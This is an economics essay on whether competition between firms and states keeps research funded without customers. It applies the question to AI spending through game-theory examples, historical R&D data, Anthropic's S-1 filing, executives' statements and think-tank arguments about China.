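# Technology races and research funding without immediate market demand

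## What the claim says and what would test it

A technology race is a contest between companies or countries to develop a new technology first. Competitors in some races have spent large sums for years before anyone could buy the result, as the United States did on its Moon programme in the 1960s. One explanation is that companies and governments keep funding research, even when there are few customers, because they fear what will happen if a competitor succeeds first. If this is also true of artificial intelligence (AI), progress depends less on how well AI products sell than on how hard their developers, and the countries behind them, compete.

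Suppose two companies are each trying to build a robot that can do all household work, and neither has sold one. Company A would spend $300 million a year on the project if it had no rivals, because it thinks people may buy such robots in ten years. Then A learns that company B is spending $1 billion a year. A concludes that whoever succeeds first will take most of the market, so it raises its own budget to $1 billion. B sees this and is afraid to cut its own budget. The two are now in a research race, a contest in which each party's research spending depends on what its rivals spend or are thought to spend. Rivalry accounts for $700 million of A's budget, and a false rumour about B's spending would have had the same effect if A had believed it.

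Near-term demand is what customers pay now, or have contracted to pay soon, for the new technology. The robots have none, but they may still have expected demand, which is what investors think customers will pay later, weighted by how likely that is. If investors see a one-in-ten chance of sales worth $50 billion a year, expected demand is $5 billion a year, and that may be reason enough to spend $300 million even without a rival.

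### Three versions of the claim

The weak version is that rivalry makes parties spend more on research than they would alone. A's extra $700 million is an example, but an extra $1 million would also make this version true.

The middle version is that rivalry can sustain spending for years without customers. This holds only if A's budget would have shrunk a good deal, or ended, without B. If A would have spent $900 million a year anyway because it expected demand, then ten years without a sale are very little evidence that rivalry sustained the spending.

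The strong version of the claim is that rivalry sustains research spending regardless of current or expected demand. Even if surveys showed that no household would ever want a robot, one company would keep developing it because its rival did. This is hard to believe of companies that sell to households, since they would gain nothing from leading in a product nobody wants. It is easier to believe of governments that want a weapon or national prestige, because they aren't seeking sales.

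In the weak version of the claim, a party spends more on research when it believes its rivals are spending more, even if near-term and expected demand stay the same. In the middle version, near-term demand is close to zero, and the party's belief about rivals' spending keeps its own research spending for years at a level that expected demand alone would not support. In the strong version, that belief keeps research spending up even when both near-term and expected demand collapse. Evidence that research spending responds to perceived rival spending supports the weak version but leaves the other two open. The difference matters for AI because only under the strong version would spending survive a general loss of faith in future AI revenue.

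### Who pays before there are customers

American research and development (R&D) cost $937 billion in 2023 and an estimated $993 billion in 2024, according to *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026), a release from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a federal agency. Businesses funded about 75% of the 2024 total and the federal government about 19%.

Governments fund research for defence, health and prestige, and to produce knowledge that no company could keep to itself. The federal government remained the largest funder of American basic research in 2024, with $58.8 billion or 40.6% of the total, according to the *Washington Update* of FASEB, a federation of American biology societies. According to *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026), industry is not structured to support this kind of long-term research, and authoritarian governments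 can hold their funding steady for longer than democracies can, regardless of short-term profit. None of these motives depends on market demand, and some don't depend on a rival either, since a government may want a cure for a disease whether or not another country is looking for one.

Companies pay for research out of the profits of their existing businesses. Most of that money goes to applied research and to development, where, as the Association of American Universities (AAU) notes, the path to a return is clearer. A company may pay before it has customers because it expects them later. It may also fund a product that brings in no new revenue in order to keep the customers it already has. The owner of a search engine, for instance, might develop an AI assistant that earns nothing because a rival's assistant could draw its users away. Economists call it business stealing when a company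 profits from an innovation by taking rivals' customers without adding to total demand.

Much of the spending in AI is on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. Spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres is capital expenditure. The cash left after running costs and capital expenditure is free cash flow. A company with plenty of it can finance a research race by itself. Once free cash flow turns negative, the company has to draw down savings, borrow or sell shares, and its lenders and shareholders must believe in the outcome too. Capital expenditure is an imperfect measure of research, since the same data centre can train a new model one month and serve paying customers the next. This complicates the accounts of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time.

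Outside investors, such as venture capital funds, buy shares in young companies and hope to sell them for more. They can profit before the company has many customers, provided that later investors expect customers to come. American firms attracted 60% of the world's venture capital in 2024, according to AAU. Even so, many technologies run out of money in what Stanford University describes as the "valley of death", the stretch between showing that an invention works and selling it on a large scale. Research funding typically stops once engineers have shown feasibility, while the cost of each unit stays high until production grows. To survive this period, a firm needs investors who believe in it or enough customers to keep it going. These failures count against any general form of the claim, because fewer technologies would fail at this point if rivalry reliably paid for those without customers.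 The Stanford review adds that companies from China and other countries more willing to invest in unproven technology may buy the firms that fail, though these buyers could be motivated by patience as much as by rivalry.

The balance between these payers has shifted toward private funders. Federal R&D funding fell from 1.86% of American GDP in 1964 to 0.63% in 2022. In the Stanford review's rough comparison, private funding for AI research is at least a hundred times federal funding. The claim, as it applies to AI today, is therefore mostly about companies and their investors, who also have the most reason to care about future sales.

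### Demand pull and technology push

Economists and historians were debating whether innovation depends on existing demand long before the present spending on AI. On the "demand pull" view, market demand stimulates innovation. On the "technology push" view, scientific discovery comes first and markets follow. Godin and Lane (2013), in *Pushes and Pulls*, trace the demand idea from its appearance in the 1960s, through formal models in the 1970s and 1980s, to its absorption into models with many factors. By 1978 the economists David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg had concluded that pure push and pure pull were "extreme and atypical examples" of an interaction between technical capability and market need (quoted in the Open University's *Third-generation innovation*). Nemet (2009), in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and government-led incentives for non-incremental technical change*, found that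 filings of highly cited wind power patents fell steeply just as government policy was creating a multibillion-dollar market, even though expected demand should raise the reward for inventing. Either push or pull could operate on a single inventor with no competitors, so the claim about rivalry adds a factor that both leave out.

### Drexler and Vinge

Two early texts on advanced AI put competition near the centre of the argument, though neither is mainly about funding.

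In *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (1986) wrote about AI and "assemblers", hypothetical machines that would build objects atom by atom. He wrote in the first chapter that "the pressures of world competition" push technology forward. In a later chapter, he considered ways to stop the research and rejected them. He argued that if individual researchers abstained, others would carry on, and that a country that banned the work would hand the lead to another, possibly a more repressive one. A worldwide treaty would need an agreed stopping point, and Drexler saw none, because ordinary computing leads to AI in small steps and "each small advance will bring medical, military, and economic benefits". Inspectors would also struggle to find a secret software project.

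The remark about benefits is, on a close reading, an argument from demand. If every small step is useful to doctors, armies and businesses, somebody is willing to pay for each one, and the research never has to survive without buyers. Another passage comes much closer to the strong version. Drexler imagines that the leading power makes safe, limited assemblers and sealed laboratories widely available, so that others have little scientific or economic reason to develop the technology independently. He expects them to do it anyway, out of "the human urge for power", but he makes this point in a single sentence and offers no evidence for it.

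*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, argues that progress towards machines of greater than human intelligence would continue even if every government feared the result. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction writer, expected such machines between 2005 and 2030. He held that the competitive advantage of advances in automation, "economic, military, even artistic", is so compelling that a law against them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He applied similar reasoning to safety, arguing that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able, and that human competition would favour the more dangerous kind.

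Vinge, like Drexler, argued against the hope that a ban could work. He did not argue that funding would continue without customers. Customers would pay for the economic advantage of automation, so his argument more or less assumes demand. He imagined that progress might stall for a technical reason, with hardware no longer improving because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex machines.

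The Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, another book on nanotechnology, supplies a link that both texts lack. In one of its scenarios, commercial rivalry and secrecy between nations turn into military rivalry and secrecy, and the new technology arrives as weapons instead of medicine or wealth. Funding then shifts from companies that need buyers to a defence ministry that can wait for results. This is one way the middle version could come true.

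### The no-rival test

All three versions depend on whether the research would have been funded without a rival. A proper test would remove the rival and keep everything else the same, including the promise of the technology and the demand that investors expect. Nobody can run that experiment on a real race, but some events come close, and the explanations predict different things about them.

| Event | If rivalry sustains the budget | If expected demand sustains the budget |
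|---|---|---|
| The rival drops out | It falls | It holds, or rises as the survivor expects more customers |
| Expected revenue falls and the rival carries on | It holds | It falls |
| One side wins the race | It falls, even if the technology is still useful | It follows whatever customers now seem likely to buy |
| The rival proves weaker than people thought | It falls when the news arrives | It hardly changes |

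The people who receive the money may also exaggerate the race. Cases where the rival proves weak would test this. If the recipients know the rival is weak but keep describing a close contest, or quickly name a new opponent, and the budget survives, then the funding depends on belief in a rival rather than on the rival itself.

In real events, the effect of rivalry is rarely easy to separate from the effect of expected demand. A company may leave a race because it has decided that the product will not sell, and the remaining company may then cut its research budget because it also expects less demand, not because it has lost a rival. A breakthrough may also persuade two companies in the same month that a market exists. If both raise their budgets, they appear to be racing, even though each would have spent more without the other. The most useful cases are those in which a rival leaves for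 reasons unrelated to the technology.

The end of the Cold War looks like such a case, but the federal R&D series from NCSES has to be read with care. In constant 2017 dollars, federal R&D funding fell from $83.1 billion in 1966 to $66.7 billion in 1975, or 20%, and again from $110.3 billion in 1987 to $92.7 billion in 1994, or 16%. These declines line up only loosely with the Moon landing in 1969 and the dissolution of the Soviet Union in December 1991. The first began before the landing, and nearly two-thirds of the second had taken place by 1991, although a defender of the claim could fairly reply that the Soviet threat had been fading for some years.

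A third fall is harder to explain by the end of a race. Federal funding dropped about 15%, from $142.0 billion in 2009 to $120.3 billion in 2016, although no rival had left the field. By FASEB's figures, China's share of world R&D rose from 5% in 2000 to 30% in 2024. In all three periods, federally funded work shrank by roughly 40% or more at businesses but grew or barely changed at universities, so that pattern does not show that a race had ended. NCSES does not give causes for these falls, and a national total combines weapons, medicine and much else. A fair test needs the budget of a particular programme, some record of why its funders paid for it, and a rival whose exit was not itself evidence about market demand.

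## The case that rivalry alone keeps research funded

People who believe that rivalry sustains research spending usually point to the danger of coming second. They argue that a company would rather waste some money on too many data centres than fall behind and risk losing the business it already has. Governments similarly fear for their security. On this view, a lack of customers for the new technology is no reason to stop while a rival is still working on it.

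### What executives have said

In July 2024, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, told investors that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". The same week, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said there was "a meaningful chance that a lot of the companies are overbuilding now". He still called the spending rational, because a company that fell behind would be out of position for the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years. The Texas television station NBC DFW reported both remarks.

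Both men were comparing the loss from building too much with the loss from building too little. Suppose a company can spend $10 billion on data centres that will pay for themselves if AI succeeds and be worthless if it doesn't. If the company doesn't build them and AI succeeds, it loses $50 billion of profit. Building is the better bet whenever the chance of success is above one in six, because at one in six the expected loss is about $8.3 billion either way. A company could therefore build even if it thinks AI will probably disappoint. Pichai's bet was safer, since he added that even surplus infrastructure would be "widely useful for us". If the company could recover half of its $10 billion, the threshold would drop to one in eleven.

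But this calculation also works without a rival. The $50 billion could be sales to new customers, which would mean expected demand drives the spending, or it could be existing profit that a competitor would take. Pichai's remark fits either reading. Zuckerberg's word "behind" implies a competitor, but he also expected the technology to matter a great deal, so he was counting on demand too.

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, put the case for rivalry more bluntly. He had already described a "cycle of competitive escalation" in which the big cloud companies see AI as both a threat and an opportunity and cannot risk waiting. He had also calculated that the industry would need $600 billion a year in AI revenue to justify what it had spent on chips and data centres. After hearing Pichai and Zuckerberg, he wrote that both now agreed with him that "game theory and FOMO" (fear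 of missing out), rather than revenue or use, drove capital expenditure. That goes further than either executive did, since they had said they would risk spending too much, but not that revenue did not matter.

By 2026 Pichai was talking much more about customers. *Alphabet plans to double capex spending to a possible $185 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports on the company's earnings call that February, when it planned capital expenditure of $175 billion to $185 billion for the year, up from $91.4 billion in 2025. Pichai spoke of "extraordinary demand" and expected a shortage of computing capacity to last all year, and Alphabet reported a backlog of $240 billion in cloud orders. He also spoke of "a very, very relentless innovation cadence", which sounds like a race. *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says AI spending still makes sense* (Nolan, 2026) describes how, two weeks later, he answered fears of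 a bubble by pointing to cloud demand again.

Contracted orders are near-term demand, so Alphabet in 2026 is a poor example of a company that spends without customers. Rivalry may still explain part of the budget. Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, listed the development of frontier models alongside cloud customers and advertising as uses of the money, and the same servers can be used for all three. One week before Alphabet's announcement, Meta had announced a near-doubling of its own capital expenditure, to between $115 billion and $135 billion. The timing suggests a response but doesn't prove one, because no company plans $180 billion of construction in a week, and both may have seen the same signs of demand.

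### A game between two firms

An example from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that affect one another, shows how rivalry can motivate research without growing demand. Two firms each earn 100 a year from existing products. Each can spend 30 on research that will improve its product but bring no new customers into the market. If only one firm invests, its better product takes 50 of the other's earnings. If both invest, the improvements cancel out and each keeps its customers.

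| | B does not invest | B invests |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not invest** | A earns 100, B earns 100 | A earns 50, B earns 120 |
| **A invests** | A earns 120, B earns 50 | A earns 70, B earns 70 |

Suppose A expects B to stay out. A earns 100 if it stays out too, and 100 + 50 − 30 = 120 if it invests. Now suppose A expects B to invest. A earns 100 − 50 = 50 if it stays out, and 100 − 30 = 70 if it invests. A gains 20 by investing in either case, and so does B, so both invest and earn 70. Both would prefer to earn 100, but a firm that stops investing while the other continues earns only 50. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

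The result does not depend on these particular numbers. Let *E* be what each firm earns from existing products, *C* the cost of research, and *S* the earnings a firm takes from its rival when it alone invests.

- If B stays out, A earns *E* + *S* − *C* by investing and *E* by staying out.
- If B invests, A earns *E* − *C* by investing and *E* − *S* by staying out.

The difference is *S* − *C* in both cases. Investing is therefore each firm's best choice, whatever the other does, as long as the cost is below the amount at stake. With 50 at stake, research that cost 49 would go ahead. At a cost of 50 the firms would be indifferent, and at 60 both would stay out and keep their 100.

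All of the gain from investing is business stealing. The two firms' combined earnings fall from 200 to 140 because they pay 60 to researchers and suppliers. Without B, A would have no rival to win customers from or lose them to, so it would save its 30. This is a pure case of the middle version of the claim, since the firms fund research with no prospect of a larger market and would stop if they had no rival.

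In this example, neither firm would invest unless customers liked the improved product enough to switch. So it doesn't support the strong version of the claim, in which research survives even though nobody wants the result. A invests because B is in the market, regardless of how much B spends. Even if A were certain that B would not invest, A would still do so, because it could then take B's customers. In a research race, however, each firm's spending responds to the other's. Modeling this requires letting firms choose how much to spend, as economists' formal models of contests do.

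### How long existing profits can pay

In the game, each firm pays for research out of what its existing products earn. As long as those products keep selling, it can do this every year without finding any new customers. Suppose instead that demand for those products declines, and earnings before research fall by 20 a year, from 100 in the first year to 20 in the fifth. In that fifth year, a firm with no savings cannot pay the 30 for research, and the race stops.

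The funding may well stop sooner, because a rival that earns less also has less to lose. If a lone investor takes half of its rival's earnings, the amount at stake falls from 50 to 40 and then to 30, which equals the cost of the research. In the fourth year only 20 is at stake, so both firms would rather keep their money, although each still earns 40 and could afford to continue.

Savings or loans could prolong the race, but lenders need a reason to expect repayment. If the market isn't growing, someone who lends to both firms is paying for research that lowers their combined earnings. Someone who lends to only one must expect that firm to win customers from the other. Either way, the explanation again depends on expected demand.

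Alphabet may be approaching this point. Its net income in 2025 was $132.2 billion, well below the capital expenditure it planned for 2026. Net income understates the cash available because it subtracts depreciation, the yearly charge for the wear and ageing of equipment already bought. Even so, by June 2026 Google had announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). The investors who supply that money will want a return, and defending the search business can provide one only if that business is worth more with the spending than without it.

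The game fits young companies less well. Suppose B is a start-up that earns nothing, while A still earns 100. If B spends 30 on research and A does not, B takes 50 from A and makes 20 after costs. If A matches the investment, B loses the 30 it spent, so B wants to invest only if A will not. A has no customers to take from B, so it wants to invest only if B does. Whatever the two choose, one of them would do better by changing its choice. A start-up in this position needs another reason to invest, usually a belief that the market will grow.

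### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was a start-up of this kind, with no older business to defend. On October 26, 2026, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that an American company must publish before it first sells shares to the public. The filing's warnings about competition are more detailed than most executives' remarks. Anthropic acknowledges that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier intelligence (reported in Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). It also warns that price competition could "adversely affect our ability to achieve or sustain profitability" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *The big takeaways and big questions from Anthropic's S-1*).

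In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes Anthropic's core business plan as to "close the loop", so that its models carry out the research that produces better models, which then do the research better still. He takes the company to be saying that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. The wording is his, but other passages in the filing show that Anthropic thinks the process has begun. It tells investors that its models already write much of its code, that this share is rising, and that they "increasingly perform our research", in a sentence quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. In an amendment of November 2, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on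 $5bn of short-term compute*.

Automation would make coming second more damaging. If one of two equally able developers automates enough of its work to double its research speed, it leads by a year of the other's work after one year, and by two years of it after two. If the slower developer waits for clear signs of demand before doubling its own speed, it only stops the gap from growing. A developer that believes this has a reason to spend before customers arrive, and the reason gets stronger as automation gets closer.

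The prospectus has weaknesses as evidence that rivalry alone keeps research funded. Lawyers draft risk warnings to protect a company from shareholders who might later sue, so a warning about rivals does not necessarily explain the budget. The loss that Anthropic fears is also mostly a loss of customers, and it has many, with revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The warnings make it plausible that rivalry raises Anthropic's spending, which is the weak version of the claim, but they are little help in judging what it would spend with no customers.

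Mills reports that some of Anthropic's contracts for computing capacity require minimum payments regardless of demand, while its customers can cut their use fairly quickly. Rijo puts the company's purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, at about $895.4 billion. These obligations complicate any future test, because if AI revenue fell and Anthropic kept spending, an observer might conclude that fear of rivals was sustaining the budget when the company was paying what it had already promised.

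Anthropic also has motives besides sales. As a public benefit corporation, it must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. A company with this purpose might stay at the frontier at a loss if it thought a less careful developer would otherwise lead. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, used similar reasoning to defend a looser safety policy. He said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training models while competitors pressed ahead (Fortune, 2026). Kaplan was talking about safety, not budgets, but he based Anthropic's choice on what its rivals do and did not mention customers.

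### The security dilemma

Governments have a stronger reason than companies to pay for research without market demand. In international relations, a "security dilemma" arises when one country's efforts to protect itself look threatening to another. The second country responds with its own defensive efforts, which alarm the first, and both end up spending more without being any safer.

Rivalry can easily keep AI research funded. Suppose country A funds a system that searches its own power grid and banks for software flaws so that engineers can repair them. The same system could find flaws in country B's power grid. B cannot see what A intends, and A could change its mind later, so B funds a similar system. A's intelligence agency then reports that B is building a tool for attacking power grids, and A's parliament doubles the budget. Both governments fund the research without wanting to attack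 or asking whether anyone would buy the software.

The dilemma is worse when defensive work looks the same as offensive work, as it does with the flaw-finding system. It is also worse when attack is easier than defence, because a country that waits to see what its rival does may respond too late. Under these conditions, racing can be sensible even for a government that only wants to be safe. It may also make sense when a new technology is about to make a country's existing weapons obsolete.

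A race between states can continue without profits because taxpayers fund it, and tax revenue does not depend on sales of the new technology. The limits on spending are how much a government can tax and borrow, and how long voters or officials keep believing in the threat. These are further reasons to take the strong version of the claim more seriously for states than for firms.

### Rivalry with China as a reason to fund research

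In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*, which describes a contest for global dominance in AI and promises economic and military benefits to the country that leads. Much of the plan, however, concerns private companies. It proposes fewer regulations, faster permits for data centres and more exports of American AI products. It also calls for federal investment in research, but only Congress can appropriate the money. The plan therefore shows that rivalry is an accepted reason for supporting the industry, but it still relies on market demand, since it aims to find American companies more customers abroad.

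The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, makes a more direct case for public money. Its *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 5*, from a series on competition with China, calls for "not losing to China" to become the top mission of federal research funding, on a par with having the most advanced military.

ITIF sorts industries by what would happen if an adversary cut off the supply. Americans could manage without imported furniture or toys, and domestic factories could soon replace them. Losing semiconductors, machine tools or pharmaceuticals would be far more serious, because many other industries depend on them and rebuilding a lost industry is slow and expensive. ITIF argues that the mere threat of a cut-off would make American leaders negotiate. It notes that politicians of both parties already accept that market forces alone will not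 produce a sufficient defence industry, and it wants them to apply the same reasoning to this wider group of industries. The economic logic is that a customer who buys a cheaper foreign chip saves money but does not pay for the country's loss of bargaining power, so market demand understates what domestic production is worth to the state.

ITIF would change the kind of research the government funds as well as the amount. It objects that most of the benefits of American basic research go to other countries, which can read the published results for free. Economists call benefits to those who did not pay for the research "spillovers" and usually treat them as a reason for governments to fund science, but ITIF sees spillovers to China as a drawback. It would move money towards engineering, which now receives 15.6% of federal support for research, and towards inventions in the "valley of death".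 ITIF is one of the few advocates to say plainly that the right budget depends on who else is in the race: "In a world without Chinese competition, support for technology might be less important."

The paper also contains evidence that rivalry does not automatically fund research, even when fear of China is widely shared. Congress used the CHIPS and Science Act to support a new technology directorate at the National Science Foundation, the agency that pays for much of the country's university research. The directorate was meant to help the United States compete in ten key technologies, but its share of the agency's funding fell from 8.9% in fiscal year 2023 to 6.8% in 2024. ITIF blames universities, which lobbied for grants that let scientists choose their own topics.

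ITIF's proposals would also worsen the security dilemma. ITIF presents them as defensive, arguing that the United States can "avoid defeat" but cannot significantly weaken China's industries. It also says Chinese attacks will end only if China becomes a free, democratic country. An official in Beijing could read this as a plan for economic war that ends with the fall of the Communist Party, and could respond by asking for a larger research budget. ITIF says Chinese research teams have one overarching mission, to beat the United States. If each side believes this of the other, both research budgets can grow even if customer demand doesn't change.

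### What to expect if this view is right

If fear of losing existing business drives the spending, the companies with the most to lose should spend the most. A search company whose product an AI assistant could replace should invest heavily, while an equally rich company whose products are safe should hold back or buy the technology from someone else. Apple fits this pattern to some extent. In January 2026 it agreed to use Google's AI in its Siri assistant, although it could have afforded to spend far more on its own models. The agreement is weak evidence, because Apple may have decided that Google's models were better value.

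If AI revenue disappoints, companies with large profits from other products should keep funding research longest, while those that depend on investors' money should cut back as soon as investors lose confidence. Government programmes should survive a fall in the stock market but shrink when officials stop believing in the foreign threat.

Racing companies should also welcome a limit that binds all of them. In the two-firm game, an enforceable ban on the research would raise each firm's earnings from 70 to 100. Companies that spend because they expect many new customers would have much less reason to want a limit, because they would lose those sales.

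Finally, the race should leave the companies poorer as a group. Earnings fall in the game because the research brings in no new customers, whereas a growing market could raise everyone's profits. Alphabet's results so far look more like those of a company in a growing market. Its net income rose 15% in 2025, and its annual revenue passed $400 billion for the first time. But those profits don't yet reflect the full cost of the build-out, because accountants spread the price of a data centre over the years the company uses it.

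## The case that expected revenue drives the spending

A drug company pays for laboratory work and trials years before it can sell the drug, and it might well do so even if no other company were working on the disease. Some people explain AI spending the same way, as an ordinary bet on future customers. In their view, a rival may lead a company to make the bet sooner, but the company would probably have made it anyway.

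### Invention and demand

The best-known evidence for this view comes from Jacob Schmookler, an economist at the University of Minnesota. In *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge* (1962), he used patents to study invention in American railroads, farming, paper making and oil refining. His larger project covered the years 1836 to 1957, and his data were most complete for railroads. He found that invention tended to follow demand. When railroads invested more in equipment, inventors later took out more railroad patents, and when investment fell, so did patenting. If scientific discoveries had driven invention, the patents should have come before the investment. His later book *Invention and Economic Growth* has a chapter titled "The amount of invention is governed by the extent of the market".

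But railroads already had paying passengers and freight, so Schmookler's evidence is about near-term demand. It doesn't directly explain research on a product that nobody can buy yet. Schmookler thought such a product still needed existing demand, but that this demand could be latent, meaning that people would buy the product if somebody made it.

Latent demand is hard to measure, which became a problem for the whole theory. By the late 1970s several studies of individual firms had concluded that market demand was the main influence on innovation, and people debating government policy often quoted them. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, reviewed these studies and objected that they defined demand too loosely to test the conclusion. To an economist, demand is the quantity that customers will buy at each price. A proper test has to show that this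 quantity rose and that innovation followed. Showing that a successful product met a need is not enough, because nearly every successful product does.

The same objection applies to AI. People have always wanted cheaper labour and cures for diseases, so anyone can attribute any AI budget to expected demand after the fact. The explanation is testable only if its supporters say beforehand how much revenue a company expects, when, and with what probability.

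### A bet with no rival in it

Suppose a project costs 100 now and will pay 1,000 in eight years if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The discount rate is the yearly return investors require for waiting for their money. At a discount rate of 10%, a certain 1,000 in eight years is worth 1,000 ÷ 1.1⁸, or about 467, today. The project's possible payoff is therefore worth about 467 multiplied by the chance of success.

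| Chance of success | Value today | After the cost of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93 | −7 |
| 25% | 117 | +17 |

An investor should fund the whole project if they put the chance above about 21.4%, and keep the money if they put it lower. A small change in belief, such as from 20% to 25%, can therefore decide whether the project is funded, even though the company has no customers and no rival in either case.

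A project's chance of success can change because of the laboratory or the market. Kline and Rosenberg point out in *An Overview of Innovation* that innovation needs both adequate technical knowledge and excellent market judgment. If there is a 50% chance that a technology will work and a 50% chance that people will then buy it, the chance of success is 25%. If the chance that people will buy it drops to 40%, the chance of success falls to 20% and the project loses its funding, even though the engineers have done nothing wrong.

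Delays and higher interest rates also lower the project's value. With the chance still at 25%, the project is worth 96 if the payoff comes after ten years instead of eight, and 94 if it comes on time but investors require 13% a year instead of 10%.

This could explain sudden booms and collapses, including the collapse of AI funding in the 1980s, but only if many investors are close to the dividing line and hear the same news. If their estimates ranged from 5% to 80%, a small disappointment would stop a few projects and leave most of them running.

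In October 2026, AI stocks fell on a report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was much lower than people had believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). In November, the Nasdaq, a stock index with many technology companies, fell 10% in a week, even though the chipmaker Nvidia had just reported that its revenue had more than doubled in a year. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, attributes much of this fall to rising interest rates, though a scandal at Nvidia also played a part. Falling share prices do not necessarily reduce research budgets, since a company that does not need to raise money can ignore a bad week.

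Croucher also mentions the telecommunications companies of the late 1990s, which spent heavily on networks and then went bankrupt in large numbers. Demand eventually caught up with the networks, but later than investors had expected. In this example, the delay was enough to turn a good project into a bad one.

### How a rival changes the timing

A company doesn't have to decide today, and it may learn more about its chances by waiting. Suppose a project seems to have a 25% chance of success, but an experiment will show within a year that the chance is either 40% or 10%, with equal probability. Funding the project now is worth 17 after costs. A company that waits will go ahead only if the result is 40%, when the project will be worth 187, or 87 after costs. A 50% chance of gaining 87 in a year is worth about 39 today, so a company without a rival should wait.

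Now suppose a rival will take the entire market if the company waits. Waiting is then worth nothing, so the company invests at once. Half the time, it would have made the same investment a year later without the rival. In the other half, the experiment would have led it not to invest, so the rival causes extra research. In both cases, an outsider sees research without customers that rivalry appears to have created. Rivals affect when research happens more than whether it happens if waiting would rarely have brought news bad enough to cancel the project.

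Data centres take time to build, so even a company without rivals can't always wait for demand. In October 2026, Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president and chief investment officer, said of long-term investment, "By the time you need it, it's too late" (quoted by Lake, 2026, in *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI to win*). A company that expects customers to need computing capacity in three years may have to start building now.

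### Jefferies and Alphabet

A few days before Porat spoke, Christopher Wood, global head of equity strategy at the investment bank Jefferies, predicted that the most likely long-term result of the AI boom was massive "capital destruction" in the United States, with much of this investment lost as cheaper Chinese models took market share. IANS's *US AI boom faces threat from cheaper Chinese models* (2026) reports that he had given a similar warning in July.

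Long Yue's Chinese-language article *Jefferies warns of a "2008 moment"* (2026) sets out Wood's reasoning. Wood used data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many AI models. In one week of late September, the top Chinese models there processed about 76 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, while the top American models processed about 14 trillion. The average market price of tokens had fallen 52% since May. Wood also worried about the $2.34 trillion of orders that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle had yet to fulfil, about half of which came from OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of them profitable. He compared this to the mortgage crisis of 2008 because the cloud companies were building data centres while relying on payments that their customers might never be able to make.

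At a conference on October 12, the journalist Alyson Shontell asked Porat about the warning. Porat replied that Alphabet was short of capacity because demand was so strong. She said it was "illogical" to accept this and still conclude that "you can't drive a return on it". She added that a good return depends on offering customers enough value and supplying computing capacity efficiently.

Porat's answer shows that customers want more computing capacity at today's prices, but not that those prices cover the cost. Demand can also exceed supply when a product is sold below cost. Rising prices are better evidence, because customers who pay more for older chips probably need them. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that Oracle renewed expiring capacity at a 20% premium, and that prices for older chips at CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing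 power, rose 30% to 50% in a quarter.

Cloud customers may still be paying with investors' money. If an unprofitable AI developer rents a data centre, the cloud company has near-term demand, but the developer can pay only while its investors expect customers later. Some of the demand also comes from the cloud companies themselves. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) reported in March that "commercial and captive demand", which includes the companies' own needs, exceeded supply at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. Analysts could not yet connect the investment to appreciable returns.

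Wood's figures also have a gap. If the price of tokens falls by 52%, revenue still grows if token use slightly more than doubles. American investors care about who earns that revenue, and his usage figures are only a rough guide to that because they come from a single service.

Wood and Porat disagree about future revenue, but both judge the spending by whether it will earn a return. Wood also expects stronger competition to reduce research, whereas in a research race it would increase it. If cheap Chinese models cut the payoff in the example from 1,000 to 500, a project with a 25% chance of success is worth only 58, and a company that cares about revenue should cancel it.

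### The reply from the rivalry view

Supporters of the rivalry view can reply that expected revenue itself depends on being ahead. They can point to OpenAI, whose revenue grew 50% between the second and third quarters, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, but then stalled. At the end of November 2026, its annualized revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal expectations. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that partly blames the poor reception of the company's latest model. Meanwhile, Google's newest model was gaining market share, and Anthropic had won many business customers. If one disappointing model can slow growth this much, forecasting a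 company's revenue largely means predicting its place in the race.

In the example, suppose success pays 1,000 to a company that keeps up with its rival but only 300 to one that falls behind. With a 25% chance of success, the project is worth 117 in the first case and 35 in the second. One manager may say the company is spending to earn revenue and another that it is spending to keep up, but both are describing the same difference of 82 in the project's value.

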